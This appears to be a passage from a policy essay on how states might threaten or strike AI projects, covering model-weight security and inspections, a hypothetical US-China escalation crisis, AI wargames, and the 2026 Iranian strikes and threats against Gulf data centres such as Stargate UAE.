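A developer has good reason to protect its model weights, because a criminal or terrorist group that stole a powerful model could use it without any safeguards, and nobody could get it back. But a rival government that can't see into the project may assume the worst. According to Barnett and Scher, if states rely on mutual threats of sabotage, security has to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out non-state groups but weak enough for other states to watch the project and disrupt it.

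That range exists only while states are much better at breaking in than criminals. AI may be reducing that advantage. When a model can get through a hardened simulated network for a median of $168, a small group can afford capabilities that once required an intelligence agency. Suppose a developer's defences once stopped 99 percent of criminals' attempts but only 60 percent of a rival state's. If better tools let criminals succeed a fifth of the time, the developer has to tighten security until it stops nearly all of their attempts again, which may also shut out the rival state.

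Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect model weights from rogue actors while making their data centres transparent to one another. These aims are compatible in principle, because a rival can learn where the chips are and roughly what they are doing without receiving a copy of the model. Deliberate transparency would be safer than leaving security weak enough for rivals to spy, since thieves could exploit the same weaknesses.

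Every inspector is another person who might steal something or be bribed to. Suppose inspections cut the chance of an attack from 10 to 4 percent, and an attack would do 50 units of damage to the developer. Inspections then prevent 3 units of damage on average. If they also raise the chance of theft from 5 to 10 percent, they benefit the developer only if a theft would do less than 60 units of damage. A developer is therefore less willing to admit inspectors when its model is more valuable, although a rival is also more likely to fear such a model.

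The number of chips at a site is relatively safe to share because it is almost useless to a thief. Details of how a model performs on dangerous tasks are much more sensitive, because thieves could use them to decide what to steal and a rival could use them to judge how close the project is to the rival's red line. Unfortunately, a rival that fears superintelligence cares far more about those details than about the number of chips. A trusted third party could test the model on the developer's premises and report only whether it was below an agreed limit, but the two governments would first have to agree on the limit and on whom to trust.

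The developer would also need some reason to think that openness would protect it. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor even though it was under IAEA safeguards and French technicians were on the site. Israel did not trust the inspections, and it could attack because it knew exactly where the reactor was. Admitting inspectors mainly gives a rival better information about where to strike, unless the rival promises not to attack if they find nothing wrong and the developer believes that promise.

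## How a threat or strike could escalate

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A government can escalate by using more force, for instance by following a cyberattack with missiles, or by widening the fight to new places and kinds of target. A strike on an AI data centre could lead to either. A threat alone could too, because the preparations that make it believable also alarm the other side.

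Strategists usually distinguish three forms of escalation:

- In deliberate escalation, a government knows that it is crossing a line and expects to gain by it.
- In inadvertent escalation, it means to act but doesn't realise that its opponent will see the act as crossing a line. In 1950 American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, expecting China to stay out of the war, and China sent in a huge army.
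- In accidental escalation, something happens that no leader intended. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency.

Threats of retaliation can discourage only deliberate escalation. Governments reduce inadvertent escalation by explaining their actions to each other, and they reduce accidental escalation by checking their own information and equipment.

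### One crisis, step by step

A hypothetical crisis between China and the United States shows how the three forms can combine. It begins when Chinese intelligence notices that a leading American developer has stopped releasing models and moved most of its chips from serving customers to internal work. Chinese officials suspect a breakthrough, but the company may just have a model that is too expensive to sell. US officials may know little more than their Chinese counterparts, and they don't know that China is worried. The crisis could end here if Chinese analysts favour the commercial explanation, or if outside evaluators publish enough about the model to settle the question.

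In one scenario, China's ambassador privately warns the White House that China will not accept fully automated AI research and wants a pause. Washington now knows that Beijing is worried but can't tell whether it would act. Washington also wonders how the Chinese found out about the research, so it looks for spies and tightens security, which leaves Beijing with less information at a time when it wants more. A quiet pause of a few weeks and a technical briefing might well satisfy Beijing, and neither government would have to explain them to its public.

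Beijing gets no satisfactory answer and publicly demands that the work stop within 60 days. Each government knows that whichever gives way will now look weak. The developer also learns how long it has. Both governments could still accept a face-saving compromise, such as a safety review that the developer says it was already planning.

As the deadline approaches, Chinese leaders order covert sabotage, hoping to gain time without a war. They may not learn whether it worked. The developer sees a training run fail repeatedly and can't tell whether the cause is an attack or a fault. As long as its engineers blame their own mistakes, the US government doesn't have to respond. This avoids open conflict for a while but brings the two sides no closer to an agreement.

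Then investigators discover an intruder, become fairly sure that it was China, and find that it could have reached systems the company runs for the Pentagon. China never meant to touch those systems, but Washington can't know that, and Beijing doesn't know how much the Americans have found. This stage is probably the last good chance to settle the matter privately, since Washington can complain in secret and Beijing can stop without admitting to the intrusion.

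The president wants to retaliate with something similar to what China did, so he orders a cyberattack on a Chinese AI data centre. The attack also cuts the power to a nearby naval base. The Americans intended a single, matching reply, but the Chinese see a base go dark in the middle of a crisis and have to consider whether a larger attack is coming. If Beijing believed it, Washington could limit the damage by immediately explaining what the attack was for and saying that it was over.

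Chinese leaders learn that the developer will be working at full speed again within a month. They order a missile strike on one of its data centres in a third country, because they think that is less likely to start a general war than a strike on American soil. The United States detects the launch within minutes and knows that China is responsible. But some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and American officers may not know which kind is coming until it lands. A warning beforehand would reduce their fear of a nuclear attack. After the strike, the president could still decide not to go to war over one data centre abroad.

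If he doesn't, the United States disperses its bombers and China puts its nuclear forces on alert, as it did in 1969 when it feared a Soviet attack. Each government knows its own measures are precautions but sees the other's as possible preparations for a first strike, and by now the AI project hardly matters. The leaders can still talk directly and stand their forces down in stages that satellites can confirm, and the risk of nuclear war gives them an overwhelming reason to do so.

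This crisis goes from the first suspicion to the nuclear alert in seven moves. If each move had an even chance of following from the one before, fewer than one suspicion in a hundred would end in an alert. If each had an 80 percent chance, about one in five would. Nobody knows the real chances, but they probably rise along the way, because a government that has made a public threat and then suffered an attack has fewer ways to back down. Stopping is much easier during the private warning than at any later point.

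Hendrycks and colleagues want states to declare their escalation ladders in advance. Such declarations might have helped Beijing recognise the American cyberattack as limited. They would also have put both governments' reputations at stake before the crisis began.

### What AI adds

Several features of AI projects would make such a crisis harder to control than an ordinary dispute. One is that waiting can look dangerous to a rival. In the bargaining model of preventive war, a state has more reason to fight now if it expects a large and sudden shift in power against it. A project close to completion also leaves the rival less time to find out whether the shift is real.

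Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that an American project is about to produce a decisive breakthrough, which would mean a loss of 200 units for China. An attack would certainly prevent the breakthrough but would mean a loss of 60, whether or not the fear was justified. Another month of spying would settle the question, but the project might finish first. If China waits and the fear turns out to be groundless, it loses nothing. If the fear turns out to be justified, China loses 60 by attacking later, or 200 if it is too late. When the chance of being too late is 10 percent, the average loss from waiting is 37, so China does better to wait. When the chance is 50 percent, the average loss is 65, so China does better to attack at once, even though its evidence about the project is the same.

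The target may also speed up. A developer with 12 weeks of work left and an 8-week ultimatum might borrow chips from its commercial services, drop some safety tests and finish in 7 weeks. A rival that sees the chips being moved then has reason to attack after 6. Finishing gives the developer some protection because deletion is so hard to enforce, though the model can't stop a missile strike. But if the developer can't finish in less than 10 weeks, rushing only frightens the rival, and the developer would do better to use the 8 weeks to negotiate.

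Cyber operations add to the confusion because an intruder who is only spying may have the same access as one who is preparing to destroy something. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the difficulty of signalling intent and the likelihood that cyberweapons will be used for first strikes among the characteristics of cyber conflict. A week after an ultimatum, an intrusion that American officials would normally treat as routine espionage could look like the start of an attack. The risk is greater if the armed forces rely on the targeted company's models or data centres, because sabotage could then disable military systems too.

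An AI crisis could also become a crisis over Taiwan. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that most advanced AI chips come from American companies such as Nvidia working with a few foreign suppliers, including Taiwan's TSMC. If China blockaded Taiwan during a dispute over AI, the US government might not know whether the blockade was the first stage of an invasion or an attempt to cut off American developers' supply of chips.

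A blockade of Taiwan would do little to stop a training run that is about to finish, because the developer already has its chips, but it would slow the projects of the next few years. A government that feared an imminent breakthrough would have little reason to start with a blockade, but one that expected to fall steadily behind might be tempted. As long as the United States and China both need Taiwanese chips, both have a reason to keep the factories running. American export controls weaken that reason for China, because a country that can't buy the best chips loses less if production stops.

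### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an error by an AI chatbot. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military had falsely stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

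Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made the mistake look like conventional analysis. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the evidence more closely and called off the operation.

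One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), the journalist Sam Biddle complains that the tech world has been too busy imagining other doomsdays to pay attention to this one.

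The claim about a war is hard to assess. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China protested furiously, but there was no fighting. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if the crew had resisted, but China might well have limited itself to protests again.

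The incident is better evidence of how false information can get through a military bureaucracy, even when nobody is deceiving it or wants a confrontation. CNN found that different parts of the military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The officials who called off the boarding could go back to the underlying intelligence, and a boarding party could at least have opened the containers. If an analyst's chatbot wrongly reported that a rival laboratory had automated its research, no such simple physical inspection could check the claim. A government that thought it had only days to act might also do so without rechecking the intelligence.

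### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in the same volume, disagree about what makes the period before AGI dangerous. Kreps starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma gets worse when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones and assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the Americans and Soviets were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is even harder to observe, because much of it consists of data, private code and the use of computing clusters.

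She concludes that the world should get through this period quickly, provided that developers make their progress visible through published test results, information about computing power and similar signs. She doesn't think they need to reveal how their models work. She also hopes AGI will help governments simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that they misread each other less often.

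Brundage thinks speed is the problem. States took years to develop the ideas and diplomatic contacts that made the Cold War fairly stable, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. He also describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that serious harm occurs before people understand what is happening. A hotline would be little use if the fighting escalated out of control before anyone could use it.

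Kreps and Brundage disagree about the annual risk of war during the ambiguous period. For example, if the period lasts 20 years and the risk is 1 percent each year, the total risk is about 18 percent. If faster progress shortens the period to 2 years but raises the annual risk to 10 percent, the total is 19 percent. Going ten times faster therefore reduces the total risk only if it makes each year less than about ten times as dangerous. Kreps expects openness to keep the annual risk down, while Brundage expects competition to raise it because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners.

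Kreps admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides its own. She also accepts that AI mistakes could compound through a chain of decisions, though she thinks they are becoming less frequent. The false report about the Chinese ship is an example of such a mistake, and it makes her hope that AI will help governments understand each other less plausible, at least until they have better ways of checking its output.

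They also have very different timetables. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable. If that pace continues, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anybody chooses to hurry, and the practical question is how to make that period less dangerous.

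They partly agree on this. Brundage suggests advance notice of major model releases and large capability gains, visits to each other's laboratories, and joint safety research. He notes that the superpowers set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, and he wants governments to prepare for an AI crisis before one happens.

### What wargames add

Nobody has yet fought a war over an AI breakthrough, so analysts have tried to learn from games. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that recommends a course of action to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme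 to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and that it wanted direct government support.

Players often recommended investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they saw ways to give developers access to sensitive or even classified data. Beyond that, players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about the safety of humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' views on the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

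According to Predd and colleagues, players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response. It would be so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures, which are slow partly because they let officials question the evidence. The players had to assess two dubious claims, a Chinese timetable and a company's announcement about its own product, and they wanted the government to get much better at judging such claims quickly.

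RAND also ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* report (2025) found that players needed to know who was behind the attack before they could organise an international response. In a real crisis, needing to identify the attacker would tend to slow retaliation, which could prevent a mistake but could also give a covert attacker time to try again.

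RAND's exercises have only an American side, so they can't show how Beijing would respond to the players' choices. In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, players act as both government leaders and company executives. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years, and concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes resorted to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI".

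The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran *Red Kraken*, an exercise about a crisis set in summer 2027. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. The agent gives the American players an opponent to react to, but because it learned from past operations, it will probably behave much as China has so far. Chinese leaders might act differently if they thought they were about to lose the AI race for good.

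All of these games share some weaknesses. Players don't risk their lives or their country, so they may be bolder than real leaders, or may try an attack just to see what happens. The designers also decide what information players get and when, which largely determines how urgent the crisis feels. The games have also been run only a few times. Even if an outcome never occurred in six runs, it could still have up to about a 39 percent chance of occurring in each one, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the exercises aim at preparedness, not prediction. They are most useful for finding out what officials would want to know in a crisis, and much less useful for estimating how often a crisis would end in war.

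A mathematical model avoids the problem of bored or reckless players but depends on the payoffs its author chooses. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models China and the United States in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the model increases instability. The result about repeated play is surprising, because the prospect of future dealings often helps rivals cooperate. Katzke and Futerman assumed different payoffs and got a trust dilemma instead.

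### Reasons to expect restraint

The historical record is more reassuring than the games. Governments have often responded mildly to covert attacks, and have sometimes pretended not to notice them. After bombing Syria's secret reactor in 2007, Israel didn't officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, and Syria claimed that the building had been a disused military site. Syria didn't retaliate, and Israel's silence made that choice easier for its leaders. Iran's best-known response to the Stuxnet worm was a series of cyberattacks that disrupted American banks' websites.

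Open clashes can stay limited too. In January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq but gave the Iraqi government advance warning. No Americans died, and President Trump chose not to strike back. When an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, killing the fighter's pilot, China held the American crew for 11 days and released them after the United States expressed regret.

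*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* observes that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated beyond it. Publicly known cyber operations have also mostly achieved less than strategists expected, and Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses. This suggests that the hypothetical crisis would most likely end with the covert sabotage, or soon after its discovery, with angry statements and perhaps a cyberattack in return.

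Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three characteristics, though not equally. Victims of past cyberattacks may have shown restraint partly because the attacks did little damage, so that restraint will be a weaker guide to how victims respond if cyberattacks start to do serious strategic damage.

Restraint can also break down. Iran responded to Stuxnet without going to war, but its clashes with Israel since 2024 have grown into open war, and each round made the next easier to imagine. Restraint was easier for the American and Chinese leaders who settled the 2001 collision, because they were arguing over one aircraft and one death. Neither side thought an apology would decide which country dominated the century.

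## The 2026 threats and strikes against data centres in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American forces. The next day its drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* calls this possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war.

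### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

AWS confirmed the cause late on 2 March. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a third in Bahrain to damage it. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as reporting structural damage and disrupted power. Some later accounts are less precise than Amazon's and count all three as direct hits.

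The attack immediately affected many people in the Gulf. Kahn (2026), also in Fortune, reported outages in banking and payments, and ride-hailing and food delivery apps failed too. *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, reports that these services were disrupted for more than 24 hours. Restoring the data centres took far longer. AWS warned in March that repairs would be slow, and The Straits Times reported on 11 September that AWS services in the region were still disrupted more than six months after the attack.

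Iran probably meant to hit these buildings. By 2 March the Emirati defence ministry had detected 689 drones and intercepted 645, so at most 44 got through in the whole country. Two of those are unlikely to have hit one company's data centres by chance. Iran also had a military reason to choose AWS, because the American armed forces use it to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow the development of AI.

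### A list of 18 companies

Iranian threats against technology firms grew more specific over the following month. Politis' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards List Major US Tech Firms as ‘Legitimate Targets’* describes an early list from Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Guards. The list named Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others, and cited military uses of their technology. Small Wars Journal cites a CSIS finding, also from March, that Iran had expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates.

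On 31 March the Guards threatened to attack 18 named companies. "From now on, for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed," they announced, according to Quartz, and they said attacks could begin at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) quotes their complaint that the companies had ignored repeated warnings to stop "terrorist operations". Although the threat referred to American companies, the list included an Emirati AI firm, G42.

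The companies could have stopped selling to the American and Israeli armed forces, but they could not end the assassinations. Iran also did much less than it had threatened, and did not come close to destroying any of the 18 companies. On 2 April the Guards said that they had targeted an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and two days later there were reports of minor damage to an Oracle building, with no injuries.

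### The Stargate threat

On 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Revolutionary Guards replied in a video to President Trump's threat to bomb Iran's power plants. TechRadar's *Iran is threatening to bomb the $30 billion Stargate AI data center* (2026) quotes him as promising, if Trump went ahead, the "complete and utter annihilation" of power plants, energy infrastructure and Israeli communications technology. The video then cut to a building site in the Emirati desert. According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), Iran had not singled out this site by name before.

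The site, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that forms the first part of the 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States and named G42 as leader of the consortium building it. G42's partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) notes that Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and G42 were also on the list of 18.

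The project matters to both governments. The Straits Times reports that the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the Emirates' national security adviser and their president's brother. But the cluster was still under construction in April. Destroying it would have cost its owners a lot of money and set them back, but unlike the strikes on AWS, it would not have disrupted banking services.

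### Did the United States meet the condition?

Trump had given Iran until 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April to make a deal and open the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of the world's oil. Fortune (2026) reported that he held off less than two hours before the deadline, on condition that Iran accept a two-week ceasefire and reopen the strait. OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded on 6 April that nobody had attacked the campus. Iran did not carry out its threat in April, nor did the United States take the action Zolfaghari had warned against.

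The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but Iranian attacks on merchant ships and American reprisals brought the fighting back in early July (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). By the middle of the month, Trump was threatening power plants again (Euronews, *Iran attacks US bases as Trump threatens power plant hits*, 2026). On 17 July, *US and Iran attack infrastructure, raising fears of escalation* (Choukeir and Abouhassira, 2026) reported that the United States had struck bridges in Iran and that Iran had responded by hitting a power and desalination plant in Kuwait.

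International Business Times' *US-Iran Strikes Now Target Power, Water Facilities. Peace Hopes Recede* (2026) lists power facilities among the places the two sides had hit, but this could refer to just the plant in Kuwait. The clearest sign that the Americans had not hit Iran's power plants is a conditional threat in Iranian state media. On 25 July, Press TV's *Which Persian Gulf power plants fueling US war machine* (2026) was still warning that Gulf power plants would be legitimate targets if someone attacked Iran's energy infrastructure. A state broadcaster would have had little reason to make the threat conditional if the attack had already happened.

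The answer also depends on how one reads the condition. Zolfaghari spoke of power plants, but Small Wars Journal takes the condition to include desalination plants, which Trump had also threatened. Iranian media reported in July that an American strike had left nearly 10,000 people in southern Iran without water. An Iranian general who wanted a reason to bomb the campus could have argued that this strike met the condition, but apparently none did.

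| Threat | Stated trigger | Did the trigger occur? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, 18 companies | Another assassination | Unclear | Claimed strike on Oracle, minor damage |
| 3 April, Stargate campus | American strikes on Iranian power plants | Not in April, no clear case since | No known attack on the campus |
| 30 November, American-owned AI data centres | A new American attack on Iran | Disputable | No known attack |

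Rezaei's November threat on CNN has the vaguest trigger of the three. Earlier that month, Trump had called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if talks progressed, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). But on 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled and the two countries as still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the spring. While low-level fighting continues, neither side can be sure what would count as a new attack.

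### What the companies and governments did

Gulf data centre projects continued during the war. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that the state-backed Emirati companies took steps to protect workers at the height of the war and carried on with the campus. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, was meanwhile seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planning more than 6 gigawatts. On 8 December, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the whole campus, and it roughly keeps to the original schedule, which called for the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

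The companies said little in public. G42 told Reuters in September that work was going to plan and that it continually reviewed the details for security. OpenAI spoke of "good progress". SoftBank declined to comment, and Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond.

The Emirates changed Stargate's design. Officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first Iranian missiles arrived, before anybody had threatened the project by name. The first phase is staying where it is, with some added protection, while the rest will probably be spread across several other sites. The Straits Times' sources describe plans for drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. Officials are also considering storing the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', inside mountains. Nobody has published what this will cost or how long it will delay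 the later phases.

Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* reported in April that the Emirates were preparing air defences around the site. Interceptors alone could not make it safe. Emirati forces stopped about 94 percent of the drones they detected in the first days of the war, but the remaining 6 percent put two data centres out of action. This is a good reason to also strengthen the buildings and spread them out.

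Washington's response to the Stargate threat is poorly documented. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had reaffirmed America's commitment to Emirati security in March, and in April the two governments discussed financial help for the Emirates if the war went on. Neither step was specifically about data centres. There is no public sign that the American government asked the companies to pause or promised to pay for damage to the campus.

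There is even less evidence about insurers. No public account shows whether they raised premiums, excluded war damage or withdrew from the project. This gap matters because a company's decision to halt can depend heavily on its insurer. The Emirati state is involved closely enough in the campus to absorb the risk itself, so the project might have continued even without commercial cover. A private developer without such a backer could not count on being able to continue uninsured.

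### A threat to one party for the sake of another

The Stargate threat was deterrence by punishment. Zolfaghari wanted to protect Iran's power plants, not to limit AI development at the campus. As with Rezaei's later threat, neither AI companies nor the Emirates could have met his terms. Only Trump could have, although most of the losses would have fallen on other people.

That makes such a threat weaker than the price of the buildings suggests. Suppose bombing the power plants is worth 10 to Washington but would create a 70 percent chance of an attack on the campus, which would otherwise be safe. If the attack would do 30 worth of damage, the expected loss is 21, enough to deter a government that bore all of it. But if only 6 of the 30 falls on the United States, its expected loss is 4.2 and it goes ahead with the bombing. Washington holds back only if it counts at least 14.3 of the damage,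 nearly half, as its own.

Iran therefore needed the Emirates to press Washington over their losses. Andreas Krieg read the November threat as an attempt to get Gulf governments to lobby the Americans, and his reading fits the April threat as well. The Emirates had a good deal of influence, since they had invested in American data centres and their national security adviser controlled the company at risk. They did not obviously use it as Iran wanted. During the war their foreign minister said that the country would not be "blackmailed by terrorists", and a presidential adviser opposed any ceasefire that did not provide lasting security. Press reports in May said that the Emirates had themselves carried out air strikes on Iran. What they asked of Trump in private is unknown.

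### What the earlier strikes did for credibility

Before March, people could doubt that Iran was able to bomb a Gulf data centre, or that it would attack an American company's property in a neutral-looking business district. The strikes on AWS largely removed both doubts. Small Wars Journal concluded that the Stargate threat was "not mere rhetoric" because the Guards had already carried out such an attack elsewhere. It also cites Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, who describes commercial data centres as large, fairly fragile and without air defences of their own.

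The strikes were weaker evidence that Iran would follow its own conditions. Iran hit AWS as part of a general retaliation, without first naming the company or telling anyone how to prevent the attack. Of the three threats, it seems to have tried to carry out only the one against the 18 companies, and that attempt did little damage. An observer in April could reasonably have been confident that Iran might hit the campus, but much less sure that it would do so because of a power plant.

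The strikes probably weakened Iran's assurances too. A country that had bombed data centres before making any demand could do it again after its demand was met. Four of the campus's partners were also under a separate threat over assassinations, so sparing the power plants would not have made them safe. This is Pauly's problem of attaching one punishment to several demands. Emirati air defences were still shooting down Iranian missiles and drones on 8 April, after the ceasefire had been agreed, which probably weakened those assurances further.

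The campus also stands near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already attacked, according to The Straits Times. If a missile aimed at the base had missed and hit the campus, outsiders might have concluded that Iran had broken its word.

### Did the threat restrain anybody?

Trump did not bomb the power plants in April, but the video probably had little to do with it. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump delay the deadline for attacks on Iran’s power plants?* (2026) counted four earlier postponements, some from before the video appeared. Trump also got a promise to reopen the strait in return for holding off. And Iran was threatening other targets that mattered more to the world economy than an unfinished data centre, including energy supplies throughout the Gulf.

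Suppose there was already an 80 percent chance that Trump would hold off, and the video raised it to 85 percent. Given that he did hold off, the chance that the video made the difference is only 5 in 85, or about 6 percent. The real figures are unknown, but when a leader often postpones, another postponement is weak evidence that a threat against him worked.

The events of July are slightly better evidence for deterrence. In April Trump had threatened both bridges and power plants. When the fighting resumed, the United States bombed bridges, but no strikes on power plants have been documented. Iran's most explicit warnings had been against attacking its power plants. This restraint is consistent with the warnings having worked, though Washington may also have wanted to spare civilians or keep its worst threat in reserve. Even if the warnings worked, nobody can separate the effect of threatening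 the campus from the effect of threatening Gulf electricity and water.

Iran's restraint is even easier to explain, because its threat was conditional. If the United States never bombed a power plant, Iran was doing what it had said it would. The campus was also not yet useful to the American armed forces, and as long as it stood Iran could threaten it again, as Rezaei effectively did in November. When Iran retaliated for attacks on its infrastructure, it hit Kuwait's power and water supply. This was closer to what Iran had lost, and because Kuwait gets 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination, the attack hurt far more people than a strike on the campus would have.

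The Soufan Center's *The U.S. and Iran Agree to a Two-Week Ceasefire* (2026) notes that escalating rhetoric has not always worked on Iran. The US and Iran both made extreme threats in April 2026, and each could claim that the other had given way, so the ceasefire is poor evidence that threats generally work.

### How much carries over to nuclear powers

Iran could attack data centres with fairly little added risk because it was already at war. On the figures used earlier, an attack that adds 10 percentage points to the risk of severe escalation is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 210. During a war, one more attack might add just 1 percentage point, and success would then need to be worth only 30. China would face the larger increase in risk if it struck an American data centre in peacetime, so Iran's behaviour is no guide to what Beijing would do in that case. It may be a better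 guide to a war over Taiwan, in which both sides would already have suffered much of the harm that escalation brings.

The trigger was also far easier to observe than any step in AI research. Everybody would have known if the United States had bombed a large power plant, and Washington could comply simply by not bombing one. There was still much room for argument about whether bridges or water supplies counted, so a threat based on a model's capabilities would be much harder to interpret.

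The strikes also do not show that force can hold back AI development. Iran hit buildings that served banks and delivery apps, and there is no sign that the strikes delayed a leading model. The United States still had nearly all of its computing power at home, out of Iran's reach.

The physical lessons apply more easily to AI projects. A few drones disrupted a major cloud company's regional services for over half a year, so a strike can cause a substantial delay even when the owner is rich and has strong reasons to hurry. The case also supports Brookings's concern about building overseas. An attacker that is afraid to strike the American mainland may still be willing to strike an American company's property in a smaller country, as China did in the hypothetical crisis. The host country would then be harmed by a dispute it can't settle.

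A great power that considered AI vital to its security would probably also respond as the Emirates did. A country that had just bombed similar buildings nearby explicitly threatened the Emirates' main project, and they finished the first part roughly on time while redesigning the rest to survive an attack. A great power would have more money for this, more places to build, and at least as much reason to refuse to comply.

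## How the public and other governments would react

A government that threatens an AI project needs its own voters to accept the risk, and it will probably want help from other countries. Voters in the target country may also react to the threat by pushing their leaders to refuse to comply.

No published survey seems to have asked people directly whether they would support force against AI data centres. Landymore's article on Rezaei's threat was headlined "Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers", but people who joke online are a poor sample of the public. The most relevant evidence comes from polls about AI, experiments about nuclear programmes, and past reactions to real threats and attacks.

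### Polls on AI and data centres

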